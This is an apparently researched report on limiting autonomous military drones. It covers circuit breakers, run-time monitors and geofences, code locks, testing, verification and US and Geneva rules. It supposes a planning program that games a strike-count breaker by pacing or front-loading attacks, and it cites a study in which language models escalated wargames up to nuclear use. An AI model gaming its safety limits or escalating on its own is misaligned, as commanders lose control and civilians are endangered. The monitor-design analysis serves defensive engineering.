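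The threshold has to be high enough to avoid interrupting a normal operation. Suppose the drones usually make two attacks every ten minutes, at random times, and a software fault would raise this to one a minute. If the threshold is eight attacks in ten minutes, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, gives a false-trip chance of about 0.11 per cent in any one ten-minute period, or 1.3 per cent over the twelve periods of a two-hour mission.

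| Breaker trips on | Chance of a false trip in two hours | Most wrong attacks a fault could start |
|---|---|---|
| The 4th attack | 84% | 7 |
| The 6th attack | 18% | 11 |
| The 8th attack | 1.3% | 15 |

The last column is higher than the threshold because the count restarts every ten minutes. A fault that begins seven minutes before the end of one period can start seven attacks in that period and eight in the next, though 15 wrong attacks is still much better than fifty. A continuously updated count of the most recent ten minutes would close this gap but cause a few more false trips. Real attacks also come in bunches, for instance when several drones reach a cluster of radars together, so the true rate of false trips would be higher than in the table.

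The battery would still need a cap on total attacks, because a fault that causes two wrong attacks every ten minutes would never trip the breaker. Counting attacks also would not detect the early stages of a spiral, when the planning program sends more and more drones towards enemy radars and the enemy switches on more radars in response. A separate breaker could measure how many drones the program has moved forward in the past ten minutes without an order from the commander.

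The breaker depends on radio contact. The command post can count only the attacks reported to it, and a drone that is out of contact when the breaker trips could still attack until its permission expires.

A stock market reopens by default after a halt because keeping it closed harms people who need to trade. The drones should stay paused until someone lifts the pause, since the brigade can usually wait. That person shouldn't be the battery commander, who wants to finish the mission, and the planning program certainly shouldn't be able to lift it. Exchanges reopen with an auction, which gathers orders before the first trade. The brigade could similarly gather the drones' reports, compare the targets with a map and then allow two attacks before it lifts the pause completely.

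Pausing the drones endangers any pilots already heading for the gap that the drones were supposed to open. Without a warning, they would fly towards working missile batteries, so the alarm has to reach the air commander at the moment the drones stop.

### No referee and no refunds

An exchange can halt trading because it runs the computers its buyers and sellers need to trade there, and they accept its rules in advance. The analogy fails even for ordinary commerce. Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former consultant quoted by IT Brew, imagines a retailer whose AI agent orders a year's stock from China at the best price it can find. If many retailers did this at once, prices would jump, and nobody could call a halt. Armies are much further than retailers from having a shared authority that could stop them.

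Exchanges have struggled to halt trading at the same moment, even though they had cooperated for decades and wanted the halts to work. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago futures exchange heard about each stock-market halt on a conference call and then had to stop trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes. Options exchanges had to cancel roughly 5,000 trades made after the halts began. If two hostile forces agreed to stop at the same moment and one was a minute late, the other would probably accuse it of cheating.

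An exchange's breaker can also trip slightly late, because the exchange can cancel the worst trades afterwards. If the eighth attack trips the battery's breaker, the first seven drones have already exploded, and that damage can't be reversed. A military breaker therefore has to trip earlier than a financial one, and will give more false alarms.

An enemy is also more dangerous than a trader, who may exploit a halt but rarely wants to destroy the exchange. An enemy who knows that eight attacks in ten minutes will stop the drones can switch on eight cheap decoys and move a missile battery during the pause. Sahoo's suggestion of secret, randomly varying thresholds would help, and so would a quick reset if the brigade can see from the wreckage that the targets were decoys.

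A magnet effect is likely in war too. If both sides expect a shared breaker to freeze the front line, each has a reason to seize ground just before it trips. If the battery's own planning program scores plans by how many radars they silence and can predict when the breaker will trip, it may also learn to bring its most valuable attacks forward, or to hold the pace at seven attacks per period indefinitely. The breaker should therefore be a separate program whose count the planner cannot read, although a planner that learns from past missions may still work out the threshold.

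### What one side can do alone

Most of these objections concern a breaker that binds both sides. They are much weaker against a halt that an army imposes only on its own forces. Knight Capital is a better model for that kind of halt than the New York Stock Exchange, because Knight didn't need its competitors' agreement to disconnect a faulty program. An army whose drones are attacking the wrong targets gains from stopping them whatever the enemy does.

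The objection about exposure is also weaker if the breaker restricts retaliation but not defence. The textbook prices show why restraint by one side can be enough. Let a be the number of strikes A's systems make for each strike by B, and b the number B's systems make for each strike by A. Every full round multiplies the number of strikes by a × b. If a and b are both 1.2, the product is 1.44, and one strike grows to about 38 after ten rounds (1.44¹⁰). If A limits its automatic response to 0.7 strikes for each one it receives, the product falls to 0.84, and the exchange dies out after B has made about six strikes in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.84) = 6.25). A can still shoot down incoming missiles, and its commanders can still order a larger response.

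This only works if B's systems don't respond too strongly. If b is 2, A has to keep its own response below 0.5. B's commanders might also read A's restraint as weakness and attack harder, which no limit on A's software can prevent. Defence is also hard to separate from retaliation, because the surest way to stop incoming missiles may be to destroy the launcher. A navy could let its ships intercept missiles automatically but require a captain's order before they fire at anything on land. It would sometimes lose a ship as a result, but the rule would keep a software error from becoming an attack on another country's territory.

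### Escalation in simulations

There is little experimental evidence on flash wars, and none of it tests circuit breakers. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, and set in a future in which both the United States and China had autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. This is a bad sign for voluntary breakers, since a government might switch one off during a crisis to frighten its rival. But this was only one game, and its human players had to imagine how machines would behave.

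Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models play the governments. In each run, the same model controlled all eight fictional nations, choosing their actions each simulated day from a list that ranged from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

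Those models date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's. The nations also acted only once a day, so the experiment tested the models' choices, not the speed of their interaction. A more useful test of a breaker would be to run two automated forces against each other thousands of times, with and without a limit on one side's retaliation, and count the accidental wars and the battles the restrained side lost. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has urged the Pentagon's AI office to model escalation and breakers along these lines.

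### A line between Washington and Beijing

In March 2020, when the index was close to the 7 per cent fall that would trip the breaker, staff at the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators. They kept the line open until everything was trading again. Rival armed forces could open a similar line without giving up control of any weapon. If a drone crosses a border because of a navigation fault, a quick message might persuade the other side to hold its fire.

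The United States and China took a first step after a summit in September 2026, when the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement does not commit either country to halt a system.

What Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November is less clear, because the evidence is what each government said afterwards. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent went further than either, saying that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found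 no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The 2024 affirmation of human control over nuclear use, by contrast, appeared in the White House's published readout.

An incident channel is most useful in the first minutes, when neither side knows whether it is seeing a fault or an attack. The officers who answer it must therefore be on duty at all hours and have advance permission to admit that one of their own weapons has malfunctioned. The other side also has to believe them, which is hard because a government planning a surprise attack would have good reason to send the same message.

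## How can limits be enforced and checked?

Orders bind only people, so a drone will reliably stay on its side of a border only if a device on board can overrule the software that flies it. If a government says its drone crossed a border by accident, the other side will want to know why nothing on board stopped it.

### A small program that can overrule a large one

In run-time assurance, a small, separately tested monitor watches a complex controller while it runs and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up,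 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The student was the primary controller, but an AI could take his place. The monitor checks each action the primary controller proposes against the limit and substitutes a simple backup manoeuvre if the action is unsafe. The monitor doesn't need to model how the primary controller decides, so according to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the monitor gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the check whenever the AI changes. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, which runs a sophisticated controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. Like Oktenli's gate, the monitor has to be isolated from the AI.

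### One cycle of a fence and a counter

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes geofences that can be a polygon, a rectangle or a circle on the map and can keep an aircraft in or out. A check has to confirm both that the drone is on the right side of the line and that it has room to turn before crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues compare a drone without that room to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it.

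An aircraft in a level turn follows a circle of radius R = V²/(g tan φ), where V is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is its angle of bank. At 150 kilometres per hour and 45 degrees of bank, R is about 177 metres. If the drone's position could be wrong by 50 metres, a drone heading straight for the fence has to start turning at least 227 metres away. (This ignores the moment it takes to bank.)

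Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, during which the drone covers about four metres per cycle, and the drone is one of the reusable kind with a cap of four attacks. One cycle for each limit might go like this:

| Step | Geofence | Engagement counter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state | 229 metres from the fence, flying straight at it | Three attacks made so far |
| Read the proposal | Carry on ahead | Fire a missile |
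| Predict the result | 225 metres away at the next check, too close to turn | Four attacks, which is within the cap |
| Act | Replace the proposal with a level turn | Store "four" in permanent memory, then connect the firing circuit |
| Record | Log the override | Log the attack |

The counter has to store the new number before the missile leaves. If the power fails after the number is stored but before launch, the drone loses one permitted attack. If the missile left first, a power failure could make the drone restart with the old count and allow a fifth attack, one over its limit.

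The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, and a fence can do the same once the drone has turned away. A counter that has reached its cap should stay locked until a commander resets it.

Fences of this kind have worked on a real fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports five flights in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, at one point rolling hard towards the fence for about 25 seconds. The monitor blended a backup turn with the pilot's commands instead of switching to it abruptly. It gave the turn a share of e^(−βh), where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes, so the pilot has almost full control when the margin is large and none when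 it reaches zero. The jet stayed inside the fence and between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of how the controls respond.

These flights are good evidence for fences, but they involved no weapons. A missile launch can't be split between the operator's command and the monitor's, so a counter has to either permit or refuse it. The VISTA also had a human safety pilot who could take over if the experiment failed, whereas a drone out of contact has only its backup manoeuvre.

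### Counting shots without knowing what they hit

A monitor can confirm that a missile was launched, but it cannot independently verify whether the missile hit a radar or an ambulance, because that evidence comes from the same camera and seeker that chose the target. If they mistake an airport's radar for a missile battery, the monitor will count the attack correctly and allow it.

Sharing sensors with the planner, which is also a weakness of Oktenli's gate, makes a monitor less effective. Hobbs and colleagues give Auto GCAS's reliability as 98 per cent. If a planner directed a drone across the fence on one flight in 100, and a monitor with that reliability missed 2 per cent of these errors, the drone would cross on one flight in 5,000 (0.01 × 0.02). But if a false satellite signal causes the planner's error, a monitor using the same signal will probably make the same error, and the rate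 will stay close to one in 100.

Auto GCAS checks its inputs for this reason. If a navigation unit failed, the system might roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so other software looks for missing signals and implausible values. The battery's drones could likewise reject a satellite position that jumps five kilometres in a second. But an enemy could shift the position by one metre a second, which looks like ordinary movement, and put the drone 3.6 kilometres off course in an hour. Detecting this requires a separate source of position, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored images.

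Limits can also conflict. A drone caught between a hillside and its geofence may have to hit one or cross the other. Hobbs and colleagues note that if separate monitors deal with the most urgent danger first, the drone may cross the geofence. Designers have to rank the limits beforehand, because near an airport it may be better to lose the drone than to let it cross.

The hardest problem is that people switch monitors off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, made it wait until almost the last moment, and gave pilots an off-switch. These choices suit a device that protects its own user, but the battery's fence protects other people. If the crew could turn it off whenever it got in the way, it would be no more binding than an instruction.

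### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for taking that choice away from the crew. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

The United States introduced these locks because it had sent nuclear weapons to allied forces in Europe with little to stop their use. American inspectors found armed German and Turkish aircraft on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of US control was one American sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to fit locks. The worries included an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

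The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to fitting locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including American ones. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder than the last: to stop a psychotic individual, to meet the legal and political requirements of US control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and to make a seized weapon useless. Wiesner thought that the available locks would probably stop individuals and would deter troops. To be useless to a captor, a weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Later locks came closer to this by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes.

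Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes, and that the government could release them to officers in the field if necessary. The lock therefore enforces whatever the government has decided about who holds authority. It also works only if people take it seriously. The unlock code at US missile silos was reportedly eight zeros for years.

### Why drones are harder to lock

Wiesner's programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to carry near the front line. Its size and likely position made it a "particularly difficult problem". Most attack drones are also small and used near the front, and there are far more of them.

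One obstacle is cost, since a $500 tamper-resistant lock would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $50,000 loitering munition but double that of a $500 quadcopter. Another is distributing the codes. As with stop codes, each drone needs its own, so someone has to deliver a thousand codes for a thousand drones to units under fire. Also, nuclear weapons are kept under guard, whereas the enemy will recover intact drones every week and have time to take them apart.

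A lock on a drone is also much easier to bypass than one on a nuclear weapon. Engineers bury a permissive action link deep inside a device that needs precise timing to produce a nuclear explosion, so cutting the lock out tends to ruin the weapon. A drone's warhead is ordinary explosive, so a soldier with a soldering iron can fit a new detonator or replace the locked flight computer with one from a hobby shop.

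*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposed coded switches on both the drone and each missile it carries. If the system received conflicting instructions, it would cancel any action it had not yet carried out and wait for a new code. This is a sensible default, but an enemy who could forge codes could ground the force by sending contradictory ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would put treaty limits on dedicated hardware inside the weapon, so that a refusal or a withdrawn permission takes effect even without communications. Hardware can enforce an expiry time or a geographic boundary that way. But if a commander withdraws a permission early, the weapon still has to receive the message, and jamming could block it.

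For cheap drones, a lock on the launch container is probably more practical than one on each aircraft. The launch unit would need one code to release fifty drones, and each drone would carry only a geofence, a counter and a clock. This would prevent a hasty, unauthorised launch by a junior officer, but not a launch by an enemy who had captured the container and had a week to bypass the lock.

### What 300 clean trials are worth

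Monitors and locks can fail too, so they need testing. If a system fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the same upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, as for the landmine tests.

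| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of at least one failure in fifty attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Three hundred trials would be a lot for a system that uses up a drone each time. Even if none failed, the result would still be compatible with a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure when the battery uses all fifty drones. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If the developers then fixed the fault, they would have to start counting again from zero.

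All fourteen test points in the VISTA flights were successful. They are stronger evidence than the first row of the table suggests, because the pilot was trying to make the monitor fail, and such a trial reveals more than a random one. The flights also show why testers should define failure in advance, since some of the fourteen points were failures under a strict reading of the g-limit.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's standard for the worst failures, about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on mathematical proof, which is more feasible for a small monitor than for a large AI model.

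The rule also assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the trials, and an enemy will try to make them different. Suppose one radar signal in 10,000 confuses the drones. A set of 300 random trials would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999³⁰⁰). An enemy who discovers that signal can broadcast it every day, pushing the failure rate near the transmitter towards 100 per cent.

A software update has a similar effect, because the trials tested the old version. If the planning program changes every two weeks, repeating 300 trials each time means 7,800 a year. A separate monitor helps because its test results remain valid when only the planner changes. Other updates can invalidate them, however. If new flight software limits the drone to 30 degrees of bank to steady its camera, the turn widens from 177 metres to 307, and a monitor still set for 45 degrees will act too late.

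### Logs and their readers

Records of use may reveal faults that testing misses. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) say that AI systems should generate detailed audit trails and that operations rooms should log every order about their use. Pilots and cyber operators already keep such logs. For a drone, a useful entry would record the software version, the permissions in force, the sensor picture, the planner's proposed action and the monitor's response.

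The log should also record refusals. If the monitor has turned drones back from the airport ninety times in a week, the planner has a serious fault, even if no drone has crossed the fence. Auto GCAS has to record every activation for much the same reason.

A single-use drone destroys its log when it hits the target. It can transmit a short record before the dive, but jamming that prevents people from supervising the attack may also block that record, leaving them unable to reconstruct what happened. A second drone could film the attack and carry the footage home. This would also give reviewers evidence from separate sensors, which they need because the first drone's log contains only its own software's output.

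The logs would be too long for people to read in full. Fifty drones whose monitors make ten decisions a second would produce 3.6 million entries for each fence in a two-hour mission. People can miss far fewer messages than that, as Knight Capital's staff did when they overlooked 97 emails. The system should therefore flag attacks, overrides and lost links for people to review, and keep the rest in case of an inquiry.

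The battery would read the logs first, in the after-action review that units hold to learn from a mission. It has reason to be lenient about its own mistakes, so a copy should go automatically to a headquarters that can compare several batteries. Engineers need the entries on faults. Persi Paoli and Afina also want investigators to be able to use the logs when someone alleges a violation of the law of war, which would narrow the evidence gap that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes. But armed forces will usually keep these records secret, so victims of an attack and rival governments are unlikely to see them.

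### Checking a rival's weapons

A rival therefore needs other evidence that a limit exists. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain why such evidence is hard to get for software. A weapon with advanced AI may look the same as one without it. Inspectors who read the code may learn how to defeat the weapon, and once they leave, its owner can install different code much faster than anyone could build another missile. They propose four approaches to this problem.

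| Approach | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspection | The software itself | Exposes vulnerabilities, and an update may follow |
| Outward physical features | Size, weight, power, endurance, payload, warhead | Restricts simple weapons along with autonomous ones |
| Observable behaviour | How an armed vessel acts near other ships | An update can change it, and some uses are invisible |
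| Computing hardware | Access to advanced chips | A trained model needs far less computing to run than to train |

Devices that report any change to the software would strengthen inspection. But an innocent update just before a conflict could set off an alarm and look like preparation for an attack. Fixing the permitted code in read-only memory avoids this, but correcting a bug then means opening up every weapon.

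Outward features are easier to trust because they are slow to change. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever their warheads, because missiles were easier to count than warheads. Inspectors could count a drone's launch rails, which limit how many attacks it can make, or measure its fuel tank, which limits its range. They could also check for an antenna, which a drone needs to receive a radio recall, though having one doesn't prove that anybody will use it. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, autonomous or not, which would be fairly easy to check. They also observe that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable, and it is hard to imagine Russia or Ukraine accepting such a ban now.

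Controls on chips look weak for small drones, since investigators found commercial Nvidia modules after the attack in Zaporizhzhia. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests AI chips that lock themselves unless they can show they are near an authorised server. It also suggests denying operating licences to chips that a government reports missing. This could work in a data centre, but on a battlefield jamming the link would disable the weapon, so no army would want such a chip in its drones.

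How well a limit can be enforced also depends on its type. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) compares a geofence with a weapon that physically can't be used for a first strike. A geofence only has to determine the weapon's location, while the other weapon has to determine whether its country is under attack, and both sides would have reason to fool it. Even a perfect geofence would reassure a rival only if the geofenced weapons made up much of the arsenal and the rival could check that nobody was building replacements without geofences.

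### If an update can remove it

Between rivals, a limit that an update can remove is close to no limit at all. An army could remove the geofence from every drone the night before an invasion, and a rival that had relied on it would be worse off than one that had never trusted it.

An army can mostly enforce software limits on its own units, even if it could remove those limits itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, constrain individuals but leave the military as a whole free to launch. A pilot on the runway could not release the codes, though President Kennedy could have. A drone's geofence can constrain a battery in the same way if the battery can't install software by itself. Suppose the monitor that enforces the geofence accepts an update only with digital signatures from two offices, one of them outside the brigade. Removing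 the geofence then takes hours and leaves two names on record. If the battery commander holds both signing keys, however, the commander can remove it alone, so an army checking whether its limits are real should find out who can sign an update.

A geofence can also protect an agreement that nobody can verify. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint. A geofence around London might have prevented the original mistake, even though the British couldn't have inspected it.

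## Who sets the rules, and what do they now require?

A geofence can protect a city only if someone requires the army to fit one. In the United States, such requirements come mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules for more than a decade. In early 2026, an AI company also tried to hold the Pentagon to the company's own limits.

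### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

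The rule on time and area is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match what the commander and operator intended. Otherwise it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. For the fifty drones, this settles part of the lost-link problem. A drone that has overrun its permitted time and can't reach the battery must break off, because it can't get that input. But a drone that loses contact while still within its permitted area and time may still attack.

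The directive sets no explicit limit on the number of engagements, though a commander could impose one as an operational constraint. It also does not require that people be able to recall every weapon in flight. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and any AI in a weapon must follow the 2020 principle of governability. Only an "operator-supervised" weapon must, by definition, allow people to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Pentagon may also approve autonomous weapons without that supervision.

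The drafters define minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and add that it doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. They give no figure for an acceptable level. One wrong attack per fifty drones might be acceptable to a general who is losing aircraft to enemy missiles, but not to the people at the airport.

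Testers must try each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. When developers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs senior approval, developers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### Three signatures, with exceptions

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signer is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within its limits, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that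 lawyers have reviewed it.

Whether a weapon needs the signatures depends on what it attacks, who supervises it and what its owners intend to do with it. Applied to weapons like those discussed so far, the directive gives these results:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty drones that attack any air-defence radar they find | Yes | They choose targets from a general class |
| The same drones, if an operator selects every target | No | They are semi-autonomous |
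| A crewed ship's guns, supervised, firing at incoming missiles | No | They defend people against an urgent attack by objects |
| An outpost's automatic gun that selects people | Yes | The exemption for defence covers only equipment |
| A drone that jams radars without damaging them | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are objects |
| Code that corrupts the radars' software | Directive doesn't apply | It excludes cyber capabilities |

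The drones in the second row lose their exemption if any intended mode lets them choose their own targets. A setting that let them keep choosing targets on their own after losing their communications link would therefore require all three signatures, even if the battery hoped never to use it.

The outpost gun shows that the Pentagon already distinguishes between people and objects as targets, much as the ICRC wants a treaty to do. But the Pentagon uses the distinction to decide who has to approve a weapon, whereas the ICRC would use it to decide which weapons to forbid.

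The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver removes the signatures and the checks that go with them, but the general rules on time, area and testing still apply. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records that Congress enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers.

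Outsiders can't easily judge how much the review achieves. In 2023, Breaking Defense discussed an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or those that did had received waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. The directive doesn't ban offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It allows any that the three officials approve, and they don't have to announce their decisions. Just Security therefore goes a little too far in reading the directive as not currently authorising any such weapon, though it knows of no reports that the United States has deployed one.

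### Tanks that scatter

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has selected a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of targets, such as one model of tank, is too broad. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, software determines which tanks the brigade meant, although no senior official has reviewed the weapon for that use.

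The directive also leaves a gap for software that plans attacks. It applies only to weapon systems, so it might not cover the battery's planning program, even though that program decides which strips the armed drones search. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would cover the planning program, but also a great deal of staff software that merely sorts reports, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't review all of it. A narrower test would cover only programs that can send orders to an armed machine without a person's approval. That would include the planning program but not a program that prints a list of suggested targets, though the list could still mislead the officer who reads it.

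### An update that was due in September

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays *Washington Post* reporting, the government had still not published a new version in late September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon has kept the three signatures or the rule on time and area, and the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

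The memorandum gives some idea of where the rules are heading. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to governability but looser, since it doesn't mention disengaging or deactivating the system. An army could argue that patching the software a week after a mistaken attack was corrective action.

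The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, but they also give every administration a chance each year to loosen the rules. A weapon that takes five years to develop could be subject to five versions of the rules.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would write the existing review process into law, which would make it harder to loosen. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the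 Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee's draft goes further on off-switches than the directive, which requires only some autonomous weapons to allow intervention during an attack. But the committee largely endorses lethal autonomy and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The legal duty to test against an adaptive enemy would achieve little if the office had no staff to run the tests.

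### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo under which the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate whatever authority is already available if no legislation comes.

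The command doesn't change any rule on autonomous weapons by itself. The 2023 directive covers every part of the department, and it forbids the heads of combatant commands from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover without the three signatures. A new commander who wanted to let semi-autonomous drones pick their own targets would still need those signatures, unless the revised directive removes that requirement.

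The command's purpose matters more. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems rapidly, deliver "persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that a drone should cost the enemy more to stop than it costs to send. The mission statement in the memo contains nothing about testing or control. One headquarters in charge of most drones could enforce common stop orders and a shared cap on engagements better than many separate programmes can. But a commander whose success depends on speed and numbers will have good reason to ask for waivers, so the officials who grant them should stay outside the command.

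### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States has also promoted rules abroad. In 2023 it launched the legally nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of other states have endorsed. The declaration's safeguards extend the Pentagon's governability principle to other armed forces.

American interest in such promises seems to have faded. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 agreed on a separate declaration about military AI, but the United States and China did not join. Staying out doesn't cancel the earlier declaration, but because that declaration is voluntary, it depends on somebody pressing governments to honour it, and the United States, its main sponsor, is now less likely to do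 so.

### From the December draft to the September report

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already contains the timer rules for mines. The convention has 128 parties, and its expert group works by consensus, so any one party can block a text.

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 contained most of the mechanisms in the battery's scheme. It included limits on force and a bar on systems significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention. It also called for states to ensure that people could deactivate a system in a timely manner "and/or" that it had a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody could recall would comply if it deactivated itself after two hours. The draft introduced all these measures with "should" rather than "must".

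The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table compares the draft with what participants and observers have reported about the final text.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Kept as a requirement for "control and human judgment" |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Apparently still in the text hours before adoption |
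| Legal review of new weapons | Still in the text hours before adoption |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Not among the reported deletions |
| Timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Not among the reported deletions |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted |
| Rules to be taken into account in design and development | References to design and development deleted |
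| Compliance with international law in general | Narrowed to the law of war |

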